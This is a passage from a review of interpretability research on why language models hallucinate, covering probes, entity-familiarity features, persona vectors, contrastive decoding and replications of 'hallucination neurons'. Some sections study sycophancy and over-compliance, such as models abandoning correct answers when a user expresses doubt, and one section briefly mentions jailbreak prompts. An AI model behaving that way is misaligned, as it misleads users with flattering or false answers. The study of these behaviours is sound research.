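Poor agreement between directions makes probes harder to reuse on new datasets. Lee and colleagues adapted probes from one dataset to another with 500 labelled examples from the new dataset. For Mistral-7B, the adapted probes had an average AUROC of 0.703, compared with 0.931 for probes trained and tested on the same dataset. That is still much worse, although Lee and colleagues describe it as a rapid recovery. Developers would also want to know whether a new probe trained only on those 500 examples would have done better.

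The direction computed from ready-made answers did no better than guessing on answers the model wrote itself. In a pilot by Lee and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered the TruthfulQA questions, getting 447 right and hallucinating on 370, and the direction scored 0.477 on these answers. Lee and colleagues also computed δ from the model's own answers, and its cosine with the original direction was −0.095. The model's true and false answers did differ on average, but in a direction nearly perpendicular to the original one.

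One possible reason is that a ready-made falsehood often contains words that the model would not have generated, and the model's hidden states may reflect this mismatch. The mismatch is smaller when the model generates the falsehood itself, because the falsehood then consists of words to which the model assigned high probability. This can't be the whole explanation, because perplexity, which measures the mismatch directly, reached an AUROC of only 0.594 on the ready-made TruthfulQA answers.

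The setting also affects how detectors compare. HaloScope scored between 0.73 and 0.94 in the HalluShift comparison but averaged 0.61 on the ready-made answers tested by Lee and colleagues, who acknowledge that its designers meant it for answers a model generates. The models and data also differed, so we can't attribute the whole gap to the kind of answer. Still, a ranking of detectors on ready-made answers is a poor guide to which would work best in a chatbot.

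### Using the direction to change answers

A shift that predicts hallucination might be a cause of it, a consequence, or a side effect of something else. The way to find out is to change the shift and see whether the answers change. Dasgupta's thesis takes this step with a separate system, ARREST, which trains a network to correct hidden states. Lee and colleagues took a more direct approach and added a multiple of δ to the hidden states of Qwen2.5-7B at layer 18:

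h′ = h + αδ̂

Here δ̂ is δ scaled to a length of one, and α sets the strength and sign of the push. They measured accuracy as how often the model gave the highest probability to the true option in a TruthfulQA multiple-choice question. Across the full range of α, accuracy varied by 5.8 percentage points. At α = +2, accuracy was higher than with any of ten random directions, and at α = −2 it was lower than with all of them. This is some evidence that the direction affects the model's choices.

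The sign of the effect is unclear, though. Since δ points from true answers to false ones, a positive α should move the model towards false answers and reduce its accuracy. The appendix describes a positive α as moving away from hallucination, which fits the higher accuracy at +2 but contradicts the definition of δ. Perhaps the formula is missing a minus sign. If it isn't, adding the average difference between false and true answers made the model more truthful, and the usual interpretation of δ is wrong.

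The experiment also covers only one model and one dataset, as Lee and colleagues point out. It scores options written by people, so it does not show that the same push would reduce errors in the model's own answers, for which δ points in a different direction.

Lee and colleagues repeated the experiment with the weights of their full linear probe, which detects false answers better than δ does. Accuracy stayed between 32.5% and 33.0%, well inside the range of 32.1% to 34.2% for random directions. The best direction for recognising false answers therefore had almost no influence on whether the model chose them, which suggests that detecting hallucinations is different from controlling them.

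## The view that hallucination has a mechanism of its own

To show that hallucination has its own mechanism, researchers need to do more than detect it. They need to find something inside the model that they can change to make the model hallucinate more or less. The most detailed candidate is a circuit that responds to whether a name is familiar. Another is a direction in the hidden states for making things up. A related method deliberately makes a copy of the model hallucinate, then subtracts the copy's predictions from the original's.

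### Features for known and unknown names

The individual numbers in a hidden state seldom have a clear meaning, because a model represents more concepts than it has numbers. A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network that rewrites the hidden state as a much longer list in which nearly every entry is zero:

x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + b

Here x is the hidden state, each d is a fixed direction, each a is the strength of that direction on the current token, and b is a constant. Training penalises both reconstruction errors and non-zero values of a. The few values that remain active on a token often have a meaning people can recognise, and researchers call them features or latents.

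In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders to study Google's Gemma 2 models. They had each model complete facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong. To find features for known names, they scored each feature by the share of known names that activated it minus the share of unknown names that did. They reversed the subtraction to find features for unknown names. In both cases, they picked the features whose lowest score across the four types of name was highest. The top feature for unknown names was active on the misspelt "Michael Joordan" and on invented titles such as "20 Angry Men".

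They next added these directions to the hidden states of the chat version of Gemma 2 2B while it answered 100 questions about unknown names. Adding the unknown-name direction made the model decline nearly every question, and removing that direction from its weights greatly reduced how often it declined. Adding the known-name direction reduced refusals only slightly, but it could make the model invent an answer to a question it had declined when unaltered, such as one about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist. Steering could also have the opposite effect, making the model decline a question about a famous basketball player. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

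The features also seem to affect recall. To answer such a question, later parts of the model copy facts from the last token of the name to the place where the answer begins. Steering towards "unknown" reduced their attention to the name, and steering towards "known" increased it.

### Declining by default

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found related features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, and traced how they influence one another. When Haiku simply continued the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it wrote "Pickleball". When a user asked which sport Batkin plays, it apologised and answered that it could find no record of him. They propose that the difference arises like this:

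1. The format of a conversation with an assistant activates a group of "can't answer" features, which make an apology more likely.
2. A name activates "unknown name" features, which strengthen the "can't answer" features.
3. If the name is one the model has learned about, "known answer" and "known entity" features become active and suppress the features from the first two steps.
4. With the apology suppressed, features for the topic determine the answer, such as basketball for Michael Jordan.

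Declining is therefore the default, which Anthropic called counter-intuitive in its summary of the work. A hallucination can occur when the third step happens but the model lacks the particular fact. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku named a famous image-recognition paper that he did not write. It declined when asked the same about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher who co-wrote the study. The "known answer" features were weakly active for Karpathy and inactive for Batson. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed these features strongly enough in the Karpathy prompt, Haiku declined that question too.

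The circuit could be a concrete form of the familiarity signal that Kang and colleagues inferred from their fine-tuning experiments. It also changes the prediction, because invention should now be most common for names the model half knows, not names it doesn't know at all. The prompts about Karpathy and Batson fit this pattern, but they are only two prompts.

Other interventions mostly had the effects expected from the circuit. Activating the "known answer" features in the Batkin prompt made Haiku name a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. Suppressing them in the Jordan prompt sometimes produced words such as "Hypothetical". However, activating the "unknown name" features did not make Haiku decline the Jordan question, and the interventions generally had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they found only part of the mechanism.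 Their method satisfyingly explained about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases come from that quarter.

### Normal values and extreme ones

Strong interventions are a problem because they may trigger behaviour unrelated to how the model normally works. Ferrando and colleagues added a direction about twice as long as the hidden state. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, repeated this on 400 questions about unknown names, and abstention rose from 33% to 79%. They then changed the unknown-name feature only at the last token of the name. Setting it to a high value that still occurs naturally raised abstention by 1.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1.2 to 4.2. Setting it to the far higher value reached by the original steering raised abstention by 12 points.

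The known-name feature failed a similar test. Gemma was 11.2 points more accurate when questions used an entity's common name, such as "Battlefield Play4Free", than when they used a rare alias, such as "BFP4F". Copying the whole hidden state from the common name to the alias recovered nearly all of this gain (10.6 points), but copying only the feature's value recovered none of it. So the hidden state held useful information about the entity that this feature didn't carry.

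Che and Li also tested a broader direction, the average difference between the hidden states for known and unknown names. They gave questions about known names the value that this direction takes for unknown names, and then did the reverse. The percentages show how much of the normal gap in abstention each swap reproduced or removed:

| Model | Known names given "unknown" values | Unknown names given "known" values |
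|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 89% | 7% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 27% | 61% |

In Llama, the direction was nearly enough by itself to make the model abstain, but the model still abstained without it, perhaps because other components carry the same information. Gemma depended more on the direction, but the direction alone was not enough to make it abstain. Because these results use values the models produce themselves, they are better evidence for a mechanism than the extreme steering. They also make it unlikely that the mechanism is a single switch that works the same way in every model.

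A direction can even have the opposite of its expected effect. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, asked Gemma 2 2B about real places and invented ones such as Norlandia. The average difference between the two groups' hidden states told them apart perfectly, but adding that difference to the hidden states made the model invent things more often. The direction that did produce refusals came from the model's output weights for words such as "cannot", and it was nearly perpendicular to their other detection direction (cosine 0.12).

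Rotating that detection direction by 15 degrees towards the refusal direction worked better. Refusals rose from 13% to 60% on harder questions, such as one about the signing of the fictitious "Treaty of Valmora". The false-positive rate was 1.8%, which is consistent with one wrong refusal among the 55 real questions. Steering therefore gave some control here with few wrong refusals, but it seems to work by making refusal words more likely rather than by strengthening the model's recognition that a name is fake.

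### Ten models that lean towards answering

The default that Lindsey and colleagues found in Haiku may not be typical. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The models received ordinary questions, with no instruction to make anything up. Some of the questions had no definite answer or came with passages that lacked the necessary information.

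For each question, Nguyen and colleagues computed a margin before the model wrote its first token:

Δ = z(best answering token) − z(best abstaining token)

Here z is the raw score the model gives a token. Abstaining tokens are those that begin replies such as "Don't know", and all other tokens count as answering tokens. The sign of Δ matched whether the model then answered or abstained in 97.6% of cases. Δ was usually lower for unanswerable questions than for answerable ones, and it separated the two with an average AUROC of 0.81. But it was still positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions, meaning the model was about to answer them.

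They then traced Δ to a small set of components, typically about 5% of the total. Components that favoured answering tended to act earlier than those that favoured abstaining, which were often too weak to reverse the result. This is almost the opposite of the Haiku circuit, where declining comes first and recognition has to override it. The studies used different models, questions and methods, so both accounts could be right, and declining may not be the default in language models generally.

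Amplifying the abstaining components up to threefold reduced unwarranted answers from 29.6% to 19.7%, but raised unwarranted abstentions from 32.0% to 41.5%. Amplifying the answering components had the reverse effect. This looks more like moving the cutoff for answering than removing a source of error. The components' names also oversimplify what they do, since removing the "answering" components made the models answer more often.

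A small classifier did better by reading the components without changing them. It cut unwarranted abstentions to 12.7% and raised the share of correct decisions about whether to answer by 12.2 points, to 81.4%. The models therefore contain more information about answerability than their decisions reflect. But the study did not examine wrong answers to answerable questions, so it does not explain errors like those SECA caused.

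### A direction for making things up

Chen, Arditi and colleagues, in 2025 work from Anthropic, treated hallucination as a character trait, alongside evil and sycophancy (excessive agreement and flattery). They represented each trait as a direction called a *persona vector*. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes how to compute one:

1. Give a language model a short description of the trait. It writes pairs of system prompts, which are standing instructions placed before the user's question. One prompt in each pair encourages the trait and the other discourages it.
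2. Have the target model answer questions under both kinds of prompt.
3. Average the hidden states over the tokens of each answer at one layer, then subtract the average for the discouraged answers from the average for the encouraged ones.

The result is v = μ(encouraged) − μ(discouraged). The mean shift that Lee and colleagues studied uses the same arithmetic, but it compares true and false answers instead of two instructions. Steering adds αv to each hidden state. As α increases, the answers go from slight embellishment to elaborate accounts of people and scientific findings that don't exist. A negative α suppresses the trait.

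A persona vector v can also be used to predict how strongly a trait will appear in an answer before the model writes it, based on the position of the last prompt token's activation along v. Developers can screen training data in a similar way, by measuring how far each example lies along v compared with what the model would produce before fine-tuning. In preventative steering, they add v during fine-tuning and remove it afterwards. Because v is already supplied, training tends to change the weights less in that direction.

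Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, independently tested persona vectors on two Qwen models and one Llama model. Fine-tuning on examples of hallucination or sycophancy raised the models' trait scores from 4–34% to 89–100%. Preventative steering at the highest strength prevented only part of the increase in hallucination, leaving scores of 77% for Qwen2.5-7B, 95% for Llama-3.1-8B and 70% for Qwen2.5-14B.

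Subtracting the vector from the original models while they ran worked better and brought both traits below 6% in every model. But when Tang and colleagues did this for hallucination in Llama, the coherence of its answers fell to 40%. A model that writes incoherent text may score low on hallucination without being any more reliable.

Preventative steering largely preserved general ability, with scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, varying by no more than 2.1 points as the strength increased. But refusals of harmful requests changed more than hallucination did. Tang and colleagues did not run MMLU for subtraction at run time, the method that suppressed hallucination most, so there is no comparable measure of how much ability the model lost.

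The hallucination direction also overlaps with a direction for creativity. *Creativity and Hallucinations Share Mechanisms in LLMs* (2026) reports a cosine of 0.74 between the two in a Qwen model and 0.69 in a Llama model. A direction for sentiment, included as a control, had cosines of −0.39 and −0.13 with the hallucination direction. Steering the models away from creativity made them more accurate and less creative. The hallucination direction may therefore represent a general tendency to make things up, in fiction as well as in factual writing.

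### Subtracting a model that hallucinates

Instead of finding a direction, Zhang, Cui and colleagues proposed in 2023 to use a whole model as the thing to subtract. Their method, induce-then-contrast decoding, first makes a copy of a model that hallucinates more than the original, usually by fine-tuning it on false text. At each step of an answer, both models predict the next token, and the method favours tokens that the original finds likely and the copy doesn't. The formula, as *HICD* (2025) gives it for a later version, is

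p(token) ∝ exp[(1 + α) log p(original) − α log p(copy)]

With α = 1, this means squaring the original's probability, dividing by the copy's, and rescaling so that the results sum to one. Suppose that the original slightly prefers a wrong answer and that fine-tuning has made the copy prefer it strongly:

| Next token | Original | Copy | Original² ÷ copy | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 40% | 15% | 1.07 | 71% |
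| Wrong answer | 45% | 70% | 0.29 | 19% |
| Anything else | 15% | 15% | 0.15 | 10% |

The right answer now has the highest score. But this depends on the copy making the same mistakes as the original with higher probability. If the two models give identical probabilities, squaring the original's and dividing by the copy's changes nothing. Very unlikely tokens can also score too highly. If the original gave a nonsense token a probability of 0.1% and the copy gave it 0.0001%, its score would be 1.00, almost as high as the right answer's. Methods of this kind therefore usually consider only tokens that are reasonably likely under the original model.

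Zhang, Cui and colleagues reported that the method raised Llama-2-7B-chat to the level of ChatGPT on TruthfulQA, and Mistral-7B-Instruct to the level of GPT-4, which is a large gain for models of this size. But a copy trained on false text also learns the style of that text, so the subtraction may partly penalise answers for sounding like typical false ones.

Later researchers mostly looked for easier ways to make the bad copy. HICD spreads out the model's attention, and *DHI* (2026) changes the training objective so that developers can induce hallucinations using only factual data. *Alleviating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Hallucination-Induced Optimization* (2024) applies the idea to models that describe pictures.

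The evidence for picture models has since weakened, although a survey, *Beyond Tokens* (2026), still lists contrastive methods among the effective ways to reduce hallucination. *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (2026) concludes that these methods do not reduce the number of objects that models wrongly report in pictures. It attributes the published gains to changes in how the models choose tokens, and recommends comparing every such method with greedy decoding and with a contrast that contains no useful information. The TruthfulQA results concern text, so this doesn't refute them, but the same controls would be a sensible test of them.

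### Inventing on request

A serious objection to persona vectors is that a model told to invent may be following an instruction instead of making the kind of error it makes unprompted. *Steering at the Source* (2026) computes a hallucination vector from two sets of prompts. The prompts that encourage hallucination all begin "You are a Hallucination assistant", and the others begin "You are a helpful assistant". A model that describes a fictitious scientist after the first kind of prompt has done what it was asked to do. The vector is the difference between the averages for the two sets, so it will include whatever distinguishes the two tasks, and that could be closer to writing fiction than to guessing that Michael Batkin plays pickleball.

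Instructions can affect features for ignorance too. In an example published on the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's online research journal, prompting a Claude model to play a small child increased the activity of an "I don't know" feature, even though the model could answer correctly when it wasn't playing a role. A feature with that label can evidently respond to pretended ignorance as well as real gaps in knowledge.

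The objection applies less to the work on known and unknown names, because the labels come from what the model could and couldn't answer. Ferrando and colleagues also looked for features that predict spontaneous errors. For questions that Gemma 2B answered rather than refused, they recorded its features just before each answer began. One feature separated wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of 0.73, which is well above chance but leaves many errors undetected. In ordinary text, the same feature is active on statements such as "the cause of the fire remains under investigation", so it seems to be related to missing information.

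For persona vectors, the evidence on spontaneous hallucination is less direct. Tang and colleagues lowered the hallucination scores of models that had not been fine-tuned to hallucinate, which suggests that the vector affects more than whether a model obeys an odd instruction. But their score doesn't show how many correct answers the models lost. The creativity results offer similar evidence, since steering along a direction computed for a different trait changed factual accuracy. The TruthfulQA gains from induce-then-contrast decoding are also relevant, because the questions were ordinary and only the copy had learned to answer falsely.

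A more direct test would compute the vector from answers the model was told to make up, then use it to rank the model's own right and wrong answers to plain questions. This kind of transfer can fail completely, as it did when Lee and colleagues applied their mean-shift direction to a model's own answers.

*HACK* (2025) is a good source of test cases. It detects errors on questions that the model can otherwise answer correctly, using prompts that never ask for a false answer. In one, a hesitant user asks for help with "these really tough questions". Annotators rated these prompts as significantly more neutral than jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Other prompts explicitly instruct the model to be accurate, so a wrong answer can't result from following instructions. If a persona vector predicted these errors, the objection would be much weaker.

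## Hallucination neurons and the attempt to replicate them

Persona vectors and the directions for known and unknown names each combine thousands of a model's numbers. Gao and colleagues looked instead for individual neurons that contribute more when a model states a falsehood, which they named H-Neurons. They picked these neurons using wrong answers to ordinary trivia questions, so the model wasn't just following an instruction to invent. In six models from the Mistral, Gemma and Llama families, fewer than 0.1% of the neurons were enough to predict hallucinations.

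### Scoring a neuron

Every layer of a model includes a feed-forward block, which works on one token at a time. The block computes a long list of intermediate numbers, and each position in that list is a neuron. Gemma 3 4B has 10,240 neurons in each of its 34 layers, or 348,160 in total. To produce its output h, the block multiplies the value z of each neuron by that neuron's own list of output weights, w, and adds up the results:

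h = z₁w₁ + z₂w₂ + z₃w₃ + …

Gao and colleagues scored neuron j by comparing the length of its term with the length of the whole output, a measure known as CETT:

CETTⱼ = ‖zⱼwⱼ‖ / ‖h‖

If a neuron has a value of 0.5 and its output weights form a vector of length 2, its term has length 1. If the whole output has length 20, the neuron scores 1/20, or 0.05. The value alone would be a poor measure of the neuron's effect, because a very active neuron with tiny output weights hardly changes the output.

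Gao and colleagues describe the score as a measure of causal efficacy. This is too strong, because the score measures how much a neuron adds to one block's output, not how that affects the model's answer. The score also doesn't account for direction, so two neurons whose contributions cancel can both score highly.

### Choosing the neurons

For training examples, Gao and colleagues sampled ten answers from the model to each question in TriviaQA, a large set of general-knowledge questions. They kept 1,000 questions that the model got right all ten times and 1,000 that it got wrong all ten times without ever declining to answer. GPT-4o then marked the words in each response that stated the answer, such as a name. The researchers averaged each neuron's CETT score over those words and, separately, over the rest of the response.

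The classifier had to distinguish the answer words of false responses from everything else, including the answer words of true responses and the surrounding words in both. This discourages it from using neurons that respond to any name or to ordinary grammar. It is a logistic regression whose training minimises

prediction error + λ · Σ|θⱼ|

where θⱼ is the weight on neuron j. The second term, called an L1 penalty, charges for every weight in proportion to its size, which drives most weights to exactly zero. The neurons left with positive weights are the H-Neurons.

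Gao and colleagues chose the strength of the penalty, λ, to maximise the sum of the classifier's accuracy and the model's TriviaQA score with the selected neurons switched off. This is a sensible way to avoid neurons that the model needs for other things, but it also biases the selection towards sets of neurons that look harmless to remove, at least on trivia.

A bigger concern is that the true and false answers came from different questions. The questions a model gets wrong every time are probably about more obscure things than those it always gets right. A neuron that responds to obscure names would therefore predict false answers well without helping to produce them. The filtering also removes questions a model gets right on some tries and wrong on others, so the method provides little information about errors a model makes despite knowing the answer.

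### Trivia, biomedicine and invented names

Gao and colleagues tested the classifier on single sampled answers, which are noisier than the training examples. Besides trivia, they used general web questions (NQ-Open), biomedical questions (BioASQ) and questions about things that don't exist, for which they cite the test set *HalluLens* (2025). Cavus and colleagues summarise the gains in accuracy as about 15 percentage points on both trivia and biomedical questions, and 11 on web questions. The biomedical result is the most impressive because the classifier was trained only on trivia, so it must have learned something that applies beyond trivia topics.

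The classifiers did not always work. On questions about invented things, the one for Llama-3.1-8B was right only 43.1% of the time, compared with 50.6% for a classifier using random neurons. Naming the manufacturer of a medicine that doesn't exist is a clear case of hallucination, so a classifier using neurons that mark hallucination in general should have detected it.

### Turning the neurons up and down

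To find out what the neurons do, Gao and colleagues multiplied their values by a factor α between 0 and 3 while the model ran. Because one neuron contributes so little to the whole output, doubling its value roughly doubles its CETT score. They suspected that the neurons promote *over-compliance*, a tendency to go along with a prompt even at the expense of truth. On this account, a model invents an answer because the question calls for one. They measured compliance in several ways:

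- Some questions contained a false premise, and the model complied if it answered without correcting the premise.
- Passages from FaithEval stated something false, and the model complied if it gave the answer in the passage.
- After the model answered a question, the user replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The model complied if it abandoned a correct answer for a wrong one.

Compliance, including with harmful requests, generally rose and fell with α. But when users expressed doubt, Gemma 3 4B gave in more often at first as α increased, then less often as α increased further. Gao and colleagues accept that simply scaling the neurons is not enough to control hallucination while keeping a model useful.

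None of these tests measures how often a model gives a false answer to a plain question. FaithEval even counts adopting the false passage as correct, as *HalluLens* explains. So the experiment supports a causal link between the neurons and compliance. A link between compliance and ordinary false answers is plausible, but these tests don't establish it.

### Present before instruction tuning

Instruction tuning, which teaches a base model to respond to requests, could conceivably cause over-compliance because it rewards replies that look helpful. To test this, Gao and colleagues applied the classifiers they had trained on the tuned models to the corresponding base models, without retraining. They had each base model complete a question followed by "Answer:" so that its output would resemble the tuned model's. The classifiers did better than guessing for all six models on all three question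 sets, and the AUROC exceeded 0.86 for the Mistral models on trivia.

They also ranked the neurons by how much tuning had changed their weights, from 0 (changed most) to 1 (changed least), so an average neuron would rank at 0.5. The H-Neurons in Mistral-Small averaged about 0.97, which puts them among the least changed. The averages for the Gemma and Llama models are reported only as above 0.58, which is a much weaker tendency.

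This is good evidence that the predictive signal appears before instruction tuning. It fits over-compliance and the simpler explanation equally well, because neurons that distinguish familiar names from obscure ones would probably also form during pretraining.

### Detection replicates

Cavus and colleagues repeated the procedure on Gemma 3 4B and on MedGemma 4B, a medical version of the same model. Like Gao and colleagues, they sampled ten answers per question and kept only questions with ten right answers or none. They used a fixed penalty strength instead of tuning it, and ended up with between two and nine neurons per test, far fewer than 0.1% of the total. These are the AUROCs:

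| Questions | Gemma 3 4B | MedGemma 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.811 | 0.735 |
| Biomedical | 0.974 | 0.955 |
| General web | 0.628 | 0.612 |

Nine of the 348,160 neurons are therefore enough to give a useful warning of hallucination on trivia questions. Cavus and colleagues also say that their results exceed the original ones, but they compare gains in AUROC with gains in accuracy, which are different measures. The labelling may also have raised the biomedical scores. Refusals counted as incorrect answers, so a question the model declined ten times would have gone into the "hallucinated" group, and refusals are much easier to recognise than false answers.

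### Why the penalty picks one neuron and drops its twin

A classifier can predict well using neurons that are no more important than many others it left out. The L1 penalty makes this likely whenever neurons are correlated. Suppose that neurons A and B always have the same score, and that the best prediction needs a combined weight of 2. It makes no difference to the prediction how they share the weight, so only the penalty matters. An L2 penalty, which adds up the squares of the weights, is included for comparison:

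| Weight on A | Weight on B | L1 penalty | L2 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The L1 penalty is the same in every row. Real neurons never match exactly, so the classifier tends to put all the weight on one neuron of the pair, and which one depends on accidental differences in the training questions. A different sample of questions could easily shift the weight to the other neuron. The L2 penalty is lowest when A and B share the weight equally, but it leaves nearly every neuron with some weight, so it doesn't produce a short list.

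Cavus and colleagues proposed five diagnostics for studies that claim to have located a behaviour in a few neurons:

1. Count the selected neurons that correlate strongly (above 0.7 in either direction) with a neuron outside the selection.
2. Repeat the selection on random resamples of the data and measure how far the lists overlap.
3. Refit the classifier with an L2 penalty and check whether the same neurons have the largest weights.
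4. Compare the effect of changing the selected neurons with that of changing random neurons in the same layers.
5. Repeat the selection on other datasets and models and look for neurons that recur.

The first three gave these results for Gemma 3 4B, using a second run on trivia that selected ten neurons instead of nine:

| Questions | Selected | Strongly correlated with an unselected neuron | Overlap between resamples | Also among the top L2 neurons |
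|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 10 | 7 | 0.47 | 10% |
| Biomedical | 8 | 8 | 0.69 | 25% |
| General web | 4 | 4 | 0.45 | 0% |

The overlap is the number of neurons on both lists divided by the number on either, so two lists of ten that share six neurons score 0.43. Of the 22 selected neurons, 19 were closely correlated with a neuron that the classifier had not selected. Correlated neurons make the selection unstable and also make L1 and L2 disagree, so the three diagnostics largely detect the same problem and aren't independent evidence against H-Neurons. Together, they still rule out treating any one list as *the* hallucination neurons.

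No neuron appeared on the lists for all three kinds of question. Trivia and biomedical questions shared four, trivia and web questions shared one, and biomedical and web questions shared none. Four is far more than chance would produce, since two random lists of that size would share about 0.0002 neurons on average. One neuron in layer 16 was on Gemma's trivia and biomedical lists and on MedGemma's biomedical list. MedGemma is a fine-tuned relative of Gemma, so this doesn't show that unrelated models share a neuron.

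The classifiers transferred better than the lists did. The classifier trained on trivia reached an AUROC of 0.868 on biomedical questions, the highest of the six transfers between different question sets. The lowest was 0.626. Different neurons can evidently carry much the same information. Lee and colleagues also found that the signal was spread widely across the numbers in a hidden state.

### Switching the neurons off

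The fourth diagnostic concerns causation. Cavus and colleagues set the selected neurons to zero, doubled them, and separately changed random neurons in the same layers. They measured the share of questions answered correctly:

| Model and questions | Unaltered | Switched off | Doubled | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, trivia | 0.496 | 0.472 | 0.490 | 0.482 |
| MedGemma 4B, biomedical | 0.486 | 0.477 | 0.467 | 0.504 |

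They conclude that the H-Neurons have a significant causal effect that random neurons don't reproduce. But the significance test compares switching the H-Neurons off with leaving the model unaltered. On trivia, changing random neurons reproduced 1.4 points of the 2.4-point fall, leaving a difference of one point, or five answers in 500. On biomedical questions, changing random neurons raised accuracy by 1.8 points, twice the effect attributed to the H-Neurons.

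If these neurons caused hallucination, switching them off should also have made the model more accurate, but it made the model less accurate. One possible explanation is that the neurons promote over-compliance, so the model declines more questions without them. The scoring counts refusals as wrong answers, so accuracy would fall even if the model stated fewer falsehoods. The published accuracy figures can't confirm this, because they don't separate refusals from false answers.

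*Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (Vaddi and Vaddi, 2026) found an even smaller effect. The study scaled H-Neurons in three models on 200 questions from each of six domains. Switching the neurons off changed the hallucination rate by 0.19 percentage points, and scaling them up threefold changed it by 0.06 points. Neither change was distinguishable from zero.

Small effects from switching off a neuron don't prove that its signal is irrelevant, because other neurons may carry the same information. But such redundancy makes a short list of neurons a poor tool for controlling hallucination.

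### Other domains and larger sets of neurons

Vaddi and Vaddi also trained H-Neuron classifiers on each of their six domains and tested each classifier on the other domains. Across five models, the average AUROC was 0.783 within a domain and 0.563 between domains. They infer that each domain has its own hallucination neurons. But their domains differ in task as well as subject. In one, the model classifies the sentiment of financial sentences, and in another it decides whether a piece of code has a security flaw. A wrong label in either is a hallucination only in a loose sense.

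Some classifiers did much worse than guessing on a new domain. One trained on code scored 0.210 on moral judgments, which Vaddi and Vaddi interpret as neurons that signal error in one domain and correctness in the other. The low score may instead come from the model's preference for one answer. When only two answers are possible, a model that overuses one makes most of its mistakes when it gives that answer, so a classifier can succeed by recognising which answer the model gave. If the model overuses the opposite answer in the next task, the classifier's ranking will be backwards. Transfer was best between law and science (about 0.7 in both directions), which both used multiple-choice tests. The results therefore don't conflict with the successful transfers in the replication, where all three datasets asked for short factual answers.

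In *Readable but Not Controllable*, Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026) studied four models on four sets of medical questions. The selected neurons detected wrong answers better than random ones only in small sets, mostly below 50 neurons. At about 300 neurons, random sets did as well. With 500 random neurons, AUROC ranged from 0.763 to 0.859, within 0.01 of the best probe for each model.

Those scores partly reflect how the datasets were combined. Meditron-7B got 74% of one set of exam questions wrong but only 5% of a set of automatically generated questions about research papers. Ranking answers only by their source dataset would give an AUROC of about 0.77, compared with the probe's 0.796. For PMC-LLaMA-7B, the corresponding figures are 0.76 and 0.767. In these two models, random neurons may have done well mostly because their activations differed between exam questions and research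 questions. Llama-3.1-8B provides better evidence for a widespread signal, since the dataset alone would give only about 0.67 and the probe reached 0.863.

Steering the selected neurons did not have a clearly larger effect than steering random ones. The average change in the model's output was 0.012 for selected neurons and 0.008 for random ones, and the 95% interval for the difference just includes zero. After correction for multiple tests, none of the 16 combinations of model and dataset showed a significant advantage.

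### Neurons for fake references

The best evidence that specific neurons affect factual errors comes from Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*. They asked Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct for academic references from memory and checked each title, author list, year, venue and DOI (a publication's digital identifier). They then selected neurons with an elastic net, which combines the L1 and L2 penalties to make the selection more stable. In the example with two identical neurons, the elastic net makes them share the weight. They repeated the selection on 20 random half-samples and kept only neurons chosen in more than 60% of them. This left between 30 and 224 neurons per field, out of 1.77 million. When they shuffled the labels, no neuron met this threshold.

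Switching off the title neurons raised the share of correct titles from 76.3% to 82.8%. Switching off the author neurons raised the share of correct author lists from 17.5% to 23.7%. Switching off random neurons instead lowered the two shares to 59.9% and 15.3%. Unlike the results for H-Neurons, the gains from switching off the title and author neurons are in the direction expected for hallucination neurons.

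These results are also based on few references. Each condition covered two citation styles, ten topics and five references per prompt, or about 100 references, so a gain of six points is about six references. Switching off the year neurons made years less accurate, and switching off the venue neurons made venues less accurate. Quadrupling the DOI neurons raised author accuracy to 23.7%, exactly as much as switching off the author neurons did. Removing so few random neurons lowered title accuracy by 16 points, which is odd because random neurons made little difference in the other studies. Until someone repeats the experiment with more references, it is best treated as a promising exception.

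The study gives little support to the idea of a general hallucination neuron. Probes on hidden states detected errors in the reference field they were trained on with an AUROC between 0.81 and 0.92, but scored only 0.46 to 0.59 on other fields. A signal that a model had the authors wrong was almost useless for predicting whether it had the year wrong, even in the same kind of reference.

### Hallucination or compliance

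The original claim holds up only for prediction. Small sets of neurons can flag many false answers to factual questions, in models chosen and tested by different teams. But the neurons on any one list are mostly interchangeable with others, so the list doesn't show where in the model hallucination happens. Changing these neurons has some effect on behaviour, but the effect on factual accuracy is small and, in the replication, hard to distinguish from that of changing random neurons.

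The larger effects that Gao and colleagues reported were on compliance. Nguyen and colleagues similarly made models more likely to answer by amplifying certain components. A model that is more likely to answer will state more falsehoods when it lacks the facts and accept more false premises, even if it has no component dedicated to hallucination. Based on the causal evidence so far, "compliance neurons" would be a more accurate name than "hallucination neurons".

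## The view that hallucination is ordinary prediction going wrong

The neuron studies found signals that predict errors but little that causes them. Perhaps there is no separate cause, because ordinary prediction produces false answers as well as true ones. The case for this rests on a theorem about prediction and two studies of models' internal activity. One found that some false answers closely resemble correct recall, and the other found that factual errors overlap with creative writing.

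### Why a model without the fact still gives a date

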